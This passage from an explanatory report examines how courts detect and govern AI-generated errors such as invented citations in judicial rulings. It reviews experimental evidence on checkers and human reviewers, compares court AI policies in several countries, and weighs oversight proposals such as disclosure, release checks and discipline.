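A court could run such a checker on a draft ruling as easily as on a brief, since citations look the same in both. The agents also found more than ten citation errors that human authors had left in the original briefs. But the test measures only how well a checker works when somebody runs it. The judges in the CorMedix and Mississippi cases both said that their chambers had issued an early draft before the usual software check.

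### Errors that a lookup cannot find

A database lookup confirms only that a case exists, so it does not catch a real case that has been misread. In *Commit or Abstain?*, M. Mikail Demir tested whether models detect when no available case supports a claim. The test is relevant to rulings because it uses passages from real court opinions.

Each passage cites a case but omits the judge's short description of its holding (what the court decided). The model has to pick the missing description from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a description in 38% to 86% of those items.

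Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items that had no right answer, but it also rejected the right answer in 26% of the items that had one.

Combining the two types of model worked better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, the figure fell to 9.4%, but the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Demir also tried giving a wrong citation ten times the weight of an unnecessary review, which seems reasonable for a ruling that binds people. Wrong citations then fell to about 2% or less, but for most pairs of models a person had to review more than half of the items.

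These were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, and they were given only the passage, not the cited case. A checker that can open the case should do better, as GPT-5 did in the other test.

Reliance on outdated law is even harder to catch, because the authority exists and may once have supported the claim. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a study of Indian law, reports that leading models were often confidently wrong about statutes that had changed, such as one amended in 2018. The rate of confident errors peaked at 31.7%.

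Williams's *From Process to Evidence* (2026) separates errors in a text from omissions, such as a controlling case or an important fact that the AI left out. Nothing in the text points to an omission, so finding one requires redoing the work. The opponent will often supply what a brief leaves out. The worst omission in a ruling may be an argument that the losing side made and the judge never answered. Software could look for unanswered arguments by comparing a draft ruling with the briefs, but none of these studies tested this.

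### Law students with an AI assistant

Williams argues that users need to know how often legal AI fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice, and that existing studies measure only the first. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the third. In a default judgment, the court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant did not respond. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are usually the only people who might spot a mistake before judgment.

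Staff review each case manually for about four minutes and miss many errors. The researchers audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a defect should have blocked the judgment entirely, and in another 10% the court should have awarded less.

In the experiment, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They judged every case on seven legal requirements, such as that the creditor had sued in time. The researchers randomly chose which students also saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with supporting quotations from the case file.

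Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. This tendency to accept a machine's suggestions, called automation bias, lowered accuracy by less than the assistant's good advice raised it.

The evidence on serious errors is much more limited, because only 11 of the reviewed cases had defects that should have blocked the judgment. Students with the assistant rejected nine of them and students without it rejected eight. Each group missed three of the six defects in the creditor's proof that it owned the debt. The students had more time and a clearer checklist than court staff, so the experiment may understate how much an assistant would help in a busy courthouse.

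A clerk reading an AI-drafted ruling has a harder job than these students, whose assistant gave a yes or no on a specific point and showed its evidence. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while explanations that helped them check the evidence could reduce the problem. A polished draft ruling is more like a free-form explanation.

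### Judges with AI tools

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial with working judges, which randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes before it answers, and training that covered invented citations and how to check for them. Another 180 judges received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 received only the general course.

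In districts with a typical share of trained judges, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases, and the rate of appeals did not rise. Trained judges used the chatbot more to improve and summarise text and less to answer open-ended legal questions, where it is more likely to invent law. In about a fifth of all prompts, judges still asked it to do substantial parts of their work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasons with little input.

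The researchers did not count false citations, and their other measures are poor substitutes for a count. The appeal rate leaves out errors that nobody contested, and decisions on the appeals may take years. To measure quality, the researchers had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the trial began. Two Pakistani lawyers together agreed with the model's choice in 70.6% of pairs. However, an invented case that fits the argument might not lower an opinion's score.

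The roughly 4,000 opinions that the researchers collected from participating judges may offer better evidence. Checking every citation in them against Pakistani case law would show whether judges with JudgeGPT cited more nonexistent cases than judges without it. But the judges submitted the opinions themselves as part of the course, so they may have picked their more careful work.

Trials of risk scores also involve real judges, though they test the effect of a score rather than a draft ruling. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in only some cases. The assessment estimates whether an arrested person would miss court or commit a new crime if released. Preliminary data showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research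 and concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them.

This is weak evidence that judges would resist automation bias when reviewing draft rulings. A risk score has no citations or reasons to check, and a judge can ignore it without extra work, whereas a judge who rejects a draft ruling has to write another one or send it back. Overriding a score also doesn't show that the judge caught an error, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on when overrides improve decisions.

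People may trust a decision even when a human has barely reviewed the AI's work. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They rated decisions by an algorithm as less fair than decisions by a human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, except among Black liberals, for whom it only narrowed. A court that only skimmed its AI drafts might therefore face little public pressure to read them properly.

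In a survey of 380 law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. The experience may have made them more careful, or they may have found the fabrications because they already checked more.

### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies planted the same error in a brief and in a draft ruling, and apparently no other study has. Researchers could take motions that courts have already decided, along with their case files, and write a passage of legal reasoning for each. Each passage would contain one planted error, such as an invented case, a real case with its outcome reversed, or a fact that is not in the file. Some readers would see the passage in a lawyer's brief and others in a colleague's draft ruling. A third group could see it in a proposed order written by the winning side, since judges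 in Georgia and California have signed such orders containing invented law.

The readers should be judges and law clerks. The researchers would ask them to prepare the case for decision without mentioning errors, because a warning would probably raise the catch rate. Some documents should have no planted error so that the researchers can measure false alarms. No reader should see the same motion twice.

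The sample would not have to be enormous. Suppose, as a made-up example, that readers caught 50% of invented cases in briefs and 35% in draft rulings. The researchers would need about 170 readings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each person read several documents, and a similar number again for every other type of error they wanted to study separately.

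Clerks could catch either more or fewer AI errors in a colleague's draft than in a lawyer's brief. They may trust a colleague more than a lawyer who wants to win, but they may also read the draft more closely because the judge's name will be on it.

The same materials could also test opposing lawyers, who would read the briefs, and lawyers for the losing side, who would read the finished rulings. The results would replace the invented probabilities of noticing an error that the detection formula uses, and would show whether opponents and judges tend to miss the same errors.

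People usually read more carefully when they know they are in an experiment. Chambers could avoid this effect by testing their own review process without warning. One clerk would insert an invented case into a draft, record whether the next reviewer noticed it, and remove it before the judge signed.

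## Rules and proposals for oversight of decision-makers

Hardly any rules require courts to test their own review processes, and before 2025 few courts had a written policy on judges' use of AI. Current policies mostly repeat lawyers' existing duty to check AI output. They differ on whether that duty binds a judge who is deciding a case and on whether anyone would notice a breach.

### The US federal courts

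The federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings. It declined to share the text with reporters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). The public knows the contents mainly from the letter that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent to Senator Grassley that October. The guidance advises judges to be wary of delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and to use extreme caution with novel legal questions. It also advises them to independently verify everything AI generates and to consider whether to disclose its use, and to whom. People who use AI, or approve its use, remain accountable for the work. The letter describes these points as "suggestions" and mentions no monitoring or penalty.

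When he published the letter, Grassley called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Such policies were still not in place a year later. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the judiciary's 24-member AI task force, said in September 2026 that it had identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, with more likely in the next year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which cites Reuters.

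The committees that write the federal rules of procedure and evidence have concentrated on AI-generated evidence. Their proposed Rule 707 would have regulated AI output that a party offers in place of an expert's opinion, but not a judge's own use of a chatbot. The evidence committee declined to advance the rule in May 2026, which put it more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee above it sent the rule back for more study in June (Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). By autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026*, a bill to create a task force on speech-to-text software, would not cover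 judges' use of chatbots either.

### California and New York

California has made some duties binding. Rule 10.430, in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), required every state court that does not prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy on it by 15 December 2025. Each policy must require "reasonable steps" to verify AI material and correct hallucinations. It must also require a label on any work for the public that consists entirely of AI output, so a document with one sentence written by a person needs no label.

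The rule covers all work by court staff, including volunteers, but it covers judges only for work other than deciding cases. When judges decide cases, California's Standard 10.80 says they "should" verify AI material and "should consider" disclosing it. A student volunteer who drafts an order with a chatbot therefore must check it, but the judge who signs the order is only advised to.

The task force that wrote both texts explained this choice in a report attached to the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025). Of the 19 who responded to its draft, six asked for a complete ban on AI in tasks such as writing opinions, and one wanted the judges' duties to be mandatory. The task force replied that the ethics code, which requires judges to decide cases personally, probably already prohibits them from letting AI decide issues or write their opinions. It left further guidance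 to the state's judicial ethics committees.

New York's interim policy, which took effect in October 2025, binds judges and court staff. They may use only approved tools, must complete training first, and must thoroughly review whatever a tool produces (New York State Unified Court System, *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use*, 2025). AI may not take part in decisions that a judge has an ethical duty to make. The policy's background text describes general-purpose AI programs as unsuitable for legal research and writing, but the numbered requirements do not include this warning. The approved tools include the free version of ChatGPT, the product whose invented citations Liu and colleagues counted.

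The numbered requirements do not include telling the parties about AI use. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that the court system did not immediately explain how it would monitor compliance. Lawyers in New York have had much the same duties since 1 June 2026, when the New York State Unified Court System (2026) adopted a rule that lets them use AI without disclosing it if they carefully review the result. Lawyers, however, also have opponents who look for breaches of those duties.

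### England and Wales, Colombia and the European Union

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) replaced an earlier version in October 2025. Today's Family Lawyer's *Judicial guidance on AI* reports that judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the guidance accepts the use of AI for summarising long texts and for administration but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's notice of the update, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), mentions an expanded warning about hallucinations. The guidance does not require judges to describe in a ruling how they prepared it.

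Colombia's Constitutional Court held in judgment T-323 of 2024 that AI cannot replace a judge's reasoning, and that judges who use it must disclose this and verify the output. The Court was reviewing a case from Cartagena about whether a health insurer should waive fees for an autistic child. In early 2023, the judge in that case had put legal questions to ChatGPT and copied the questions and answers into the ruling. The Court found no breach of due process because the judge had reached the decision before consulting the chatbot. It ordered the body that administers Colombia's courts to issue guidelines, which followed in December 2024.

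The EU's AI Act imposes the most detailed duties, many of them on the companies that make the tools. It classes as high-risk any AI system intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. Courts that use them must assign competent staff to oversee them and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A person seriously affected by a decision based on the system's output can demand an explanation of the system's role. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may not hold.

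The classification depends on how the maker intends the tool to be used. A law clerk who opens a general chatbot in a browser is probably not using a high-risk system, although such chatbots caused the errors in New Jersey and Mississippi. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* argues more broadly that the Act's guarantees of oversight may remain formal unless judges have practical ways to scrutinise the output.

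### Agencies

Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board bans deciding cases with AI, and the country's Federal Court announced in December 2023 that it would not use AI to make its judgments without first consulting the public.

US immigration judges work for the Justice Department, so the guidance for federal courts does not apply to them. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires government agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it, train the people who operate it and, where appropriate, let those affected appeal to a human. AI is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. An immigration judge who asks a chatbot for a precedent and then decides the case alone could reasonably conclude that the memorandum does not apply. The immigration courts' own August 2025 memorandum on generative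 AI is mainly about what the parties file.

| Rules | Do they bind a judge who is deciding a case? | Must the judge disclose AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | No | The judge should consider it |
| California | No, although staff have binding duties | The judge should consider it |
| New York | Yes | No |
| England and Wales | No, but the judge is personally responsible for the ruling | No |
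| Colombia | Yes, under the Constitutional Court's judgment | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Partly, through duties on courts that use high-risk tools | A person affected can ask for an explanation |

### Banning AI in chambers

Neals chose a ban, which has the advantage that the parties know a person wrote the reasons. A ban would also avoid the doubt about authorship that led to the conviction in Esquel being overturned.

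Some judges think bans waste a chance to reduce delay. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, wrote a 130-page order in the usual way and, after releasing it, had an AI tool draft the findings of fact from the public filings. He told Bloomberg Law that AI could have cut the time from ten months to two. That figure is an estimate from a single case, and Rodriguez already knew the outcome and what a correct draft should contain, which a judge starting from an AI draft wouldn't. Still, even half the saving would matter to parties who wait most of a year for a ruling.

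The California task force found that a ban is also hard to word. One response proposed banning AI from any task that might affect the substance of a decision, which would have ruled out ordinary legal research tools and perhaps grammar checkers. A narrower ban on drafting with general chatbots would avoid that problem but would still be hard to enforce. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California who uses AI for first drafts of some orders, told Bloomberg Law that interns now arrive having learned to write with it and may think that's fine. Pemberton (2026), in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, an account of a judges' panel hosted by a legal software company, also favours practical guardrails in chambers over blanket bans.

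A ban is a reasonable rule about who should write rulings, but it offers weak protection against fabricated citations. It would not have prevented the orders in Georgia and California that lawyers drafted and judges signed.

### Making judges check

A duty to check covers every source of error, including a lawyer's draft and a clerk's own carelessness. The usual wording, "reasonable steps", is too loose, because Neals and Wingate both had review procedures that would have sounded reasonable, and in both cases somebody skipped them. A stricter version would have a named person open every cited authority, compare every quotation with its source, match every stated fact to a document in the file, and sign a statement that they had done so before the judge signs the ruling. Emadi, the Georgia judge, already requires something similar of lawyers who use AI.

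If each citation takes five minutes, a ruling with 40 citations takes a little over three hours to check. A federal judge with law clerks has time for that, but a state trial judge without a clerk, who may have to decide several motions in a day, often does not. Such a judge could cite fewer authorities, which would also improve many routine orders.

Some staff would sign without checking, but a false statement of this kind is employee misconduct, and a court can deal with it without reopening the merits of the ruling.

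To meet a duty to check, judges also need to know what their tools get wrong. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* reports that Rodriguez has called courts "woefully deficient" at vetting AI tools and training judges to use them. It contrasts New Jersey, whose state courts built their own AI system, with Cook County, Illinois, whose court had yet to offer judges any guidance. Judges seem interested in training, since almost 74% of the federal judges who were offered AI training attended it, according to Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*.

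### Disclosure in the ruling

*VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a decision of the UK's First-tier Tribunal, is an example of how a judge can disclose AI use. The tax judge Christopher McNall was deciding a request for documents without a hearing. He stated in the decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the parties' papers, had checked the summaries, and had not used it for legal research. He said the case suited this approach because he had no witnesses to assess. The explanation takes up a few paragraphs, and a losing party who reads it knows to look for a misread document rather than an invented case.

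*Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines by five judges and a professor, gives a principled reason for disclosure. Judges normally have to decide on what the parties put before them, but AI can bring in material that the parties never saw and could not answer. A party therefore has a fair claim to know when that happens.

Judges have sensible objections to a general duty to disclose AI use. They don't list the research their clerks did, and AI is now built into so many products that such a duty would put the same sentence at the end of every ruling. Disclosure could also invite appeals that attack the tool rather than the reasoning. Both problems shrink if the duty applies only when generative AI drafted part of the text or supplied an authority or fact that neither side had raised. That duty would cover the research behind the CorMedix opinion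 but not the use of a spelling checker.

Far fewer people have a reason to check a ruling than a brief, so a warning is more useful in a ruling. That is a reason to require disclosure from judges, even if it may seem unfair when New York does not require it from lawyers. Disclosure also gives the losing party some evidence of whether an error was harmless.

Disclosure still fails when someone hides their use of AI. Neals could not have disclosed what his intern hid from him. Disclosure therefore works only alongside checks that find false citations whether or not anyone admits using AI.

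### Automated checks before release

According to InternetUA, Thomas and Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit told reporters that the Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits already use AI to check tens of thousands of appeal documents against local filing rules. The software doesn't reject filings. If it finds a defect, the clerk's office asks the party to fix it. Courts could check their own rulings the same way before releasing them.

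If the filing system accepted a ruling only after citation-checking software had run, chambers could not skip the check by accident, as they did in the CorMedix and Mississippi cases. Judges would need a way to override the system in an emergency, since Wingate's restraining order went out on a Sunday, but the system could record the override and run the check the next morning.

Current citation checkers raise many false alarms and miss some misdescribed cases, and a clean report could make a tired clerk less careful. A court can reduce false alarms by blocking a decision's release only when the software cannot find a cited case or quotation, and by sending doubts about meaning to a person as comments. Careless review is harder to prevent, but chambers could measure how serious it is by testing their own reviewers with planted errors.

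Checking draft opinions with outside software also raises a confidentiality problem. CorMedix is publicly traded, and anyone who saw a draft of the opinion before its release could have traded on it. A court should therefore not upload whole drafts to an outside company. It can instead submit only a list of the citations and quotations to be checked, without revealing who won.

### Keeping the withdrawn text public

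Scientific journals that retract a paper normally leave it online with a clear mark on each page. They also publish a notice explaining the reason, so readers who relied on the paper can find out what was wrong with it. Courts could do the same by moving a withdrawn ruling to a marked entry on the docket, linking it to its replacement and listing the changes.

Neals and Wingate removed their originals so that nobody would cite them, but a person who already has a copy may never learn that the court withdrew it. Keeping the original public and marking it as withdrawn would be safer. It would also give appeal courts direct access to the text, whereas the Fifth Circuit depended on a party to supply it.

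The one good reason to hide part of an order is that it may attribute invented statements or conduct to a real person, who should not have to live with the accusation in a public record. The court can black out that passage and leave the rest.

This proposal is less burdensome than any of the others. It adds no work before a ruling, penalises nobody and does not depend on proof that AI caused the error. It mainly disadvantages judges who would prefer that nobody compare the two versions, and that preference deserves little weight.

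### Sending the case to a different judge

The Fifth Circuit treated reassignment as exceptional. Canada's Federal Court reassigns cases routinely, and it sent *Horvath* to a new member without finding bias. A new decision-maker has no earlier conclusion to defend. Routine reassignment does not mark anyone as unfit, and it prevents disputes over who should rehear a case, like the one that delayed the Buckeye Trust appeal.

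Automatic reassignment would suit trial courts less well than tribunals with many members, which can easily replace one. A rural court may have a single judge, and a judge who has heard weeks of testimony knows things that a transcript does not convey. Like a rule that any fabrication invalidates a ruling, automatic reassignment would also lead parties to hunt for trivial errors and give judges a reason to hide their own.

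A workable rule would let judges keep a case if they corrected the error promptly and explained it. It would reassign the case to another judge if the false material concerned the evidence, or if the judge refused to account for it. Under that rule, Neals would probably have kept CorMedix, though his footnote about a "preliminary draft" explained very little, and Wingate would have lost the Mississippi case more than a year earlier than he did.

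### Disciplining the judge

Federal judges already discipline one another under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Newman's Roadblocks Guide Judicial Conduct Reform Bill* think the Act has worked well, but they say the long suspension of Judge Pauline Newman exposed gaps that a new bill would address. Newman's colleagues stopped giving her cases in 2023 after she refused medical tests they had ordered. The dispute, which did not involve AI, shows that judges can take a colleague off cases without Congress. The Act lists a temporary halt to new cases and private or public censure as sanctions. It does not list fines, and the Constitution forbids cutting a federal judge's pay.

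The Act excludes complaints about the merits of a ruling, so a complaint over an invented case would have to concern the judge's conduct around the error, such as signing a draft without reading it, ignoring a warning that an order contains false material or misleading the parties about how it got there. The Ninth Circuit similarly based much of Sethi's penalty on the explanations he gave after the errors came out. In Brazil, the National Council of Justice, which supervises the country's judges, opened an inquiry in 2023 into a federal judge whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The judge blamed a member of staff.

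The best argument against discipline is that it would discourage judges from admitting their mistakes. American aviation regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days. Courts could offer similar protection to judges who publicly correct their rulings, and reserve discipline for concealment and repeated failures to check.

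### Binding power and independence

Grassley believes judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because rulings are binding. On this view, a decision-maker's duty of care should increase with the harm an error can do and the difficulty of detecting it.

Defenders of judicial independence argue that judges can rule against governments because governments cannot punish them for it. Almost every long ruling contains some citation error, so an outside body with power to punish such errors could punish whichever judges it chose. Wingate, for example, had blocked a state's law on a politically divisive subject. If politicians who supported the law could have fined him for the invented plaintiffs, nobody could have been sure whether the injunction was the real reason. In the UK, when a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in the courts, the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, replied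 that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025). Defenders of independence add that appeals correct errors and that publicity embarrasses judges who make them.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a stricter duty doesn't require punishment from outside the courts. Courts can adopt their own release checks and disclosure rules, and keep original rulings public, without giving politicians power over judges. In *Beyond chatbots*, Schwartz (2026), a California judge, wants the state's judiciary to evaluate openly when AI can responsibly assist with deciding cases, which is also a task for courts rather than legislators.

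People still disagree about whether appeal and publicity are enough if courts adopt no rules of their own. In the cases described so far, appeal did little unless the losing party was rich or well represented, and publicity came from lawyers who happened to keep copies. Defenders can reply that the errors that surfaced were corrected, but these mechanisms are good at correcting errors that surface, so this is little evidence about the errors that didn't.

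### Decisions that nobody reviews

The US Supreme Court is hard to oversee because no court can reverse its decisions and no body enforces the code of conduct it adopted in 2023. The random-sample survey of federal judges' AI use left out the justices, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*.

The Court has made a comparable mistake without AI. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008) it held that states may not execute people for raping a child who survives. Its opinion counted the jurisdictions that allowed such executions and stated that federal law did not. Congress had authorised the penalty in military law two years earlier, but none of the lawyers in the case had mentioned it. A military law blogger noticed the error within days. Louisiana asked for a rehearing. The Court took further briefs, then refused to reconsider and added a footnote.

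Publicity exposed that error faster than any appeal would have. A Supreme Court opinion also circulates among the justices before release, and dissenters have good reason to attack it, so an invented case would be unlikely to survive for long. But publicity could not ensure that someone independent decided whether the mistake mattered. The justices who had written and joined the opinion took part in that decision, much as Wingate ruled on his own excuse.

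Outside sanctions would be most dangerous at the Supreme Court, because only Congress could impose them, through impeachment. The argument for independence is therefore strongest in a final court, and so is the argument that the court should bind itself in advance. It could publish a rule that a justice who did not write the opinion will answer any reported fabrication in writing. Even this rule would not help with orders issued without reasons, which the Court often uses for urgent requests, because they contain no citations for outsiders to check.

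Errors are even harder to correct when a consular officer refuses a visa. American courts generally will not review the refusal, as the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024). The applicant usually learns little more than which section of the statute the officer applied, and visa records are confidential by law. If a chatbot's summary attributed someone else's criminal record to the applicant, neither an appeal nor a newspaper would be likely to reveal the error. Disclosing the use of AI would help only if the applicant also received the summary.

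Independence does not protect consular officers from oversight, because they are employees of the State Department. The department can inspect their work, record which tools they use and forbid tools it has not tested. Supervisors already have to review a share of visa refusals, and they could compare the facts in any AI-assisted refusal with the applicant's documents. They could choose the files at random, because applicants who were wrongly refused don't know enough to ask for a review.
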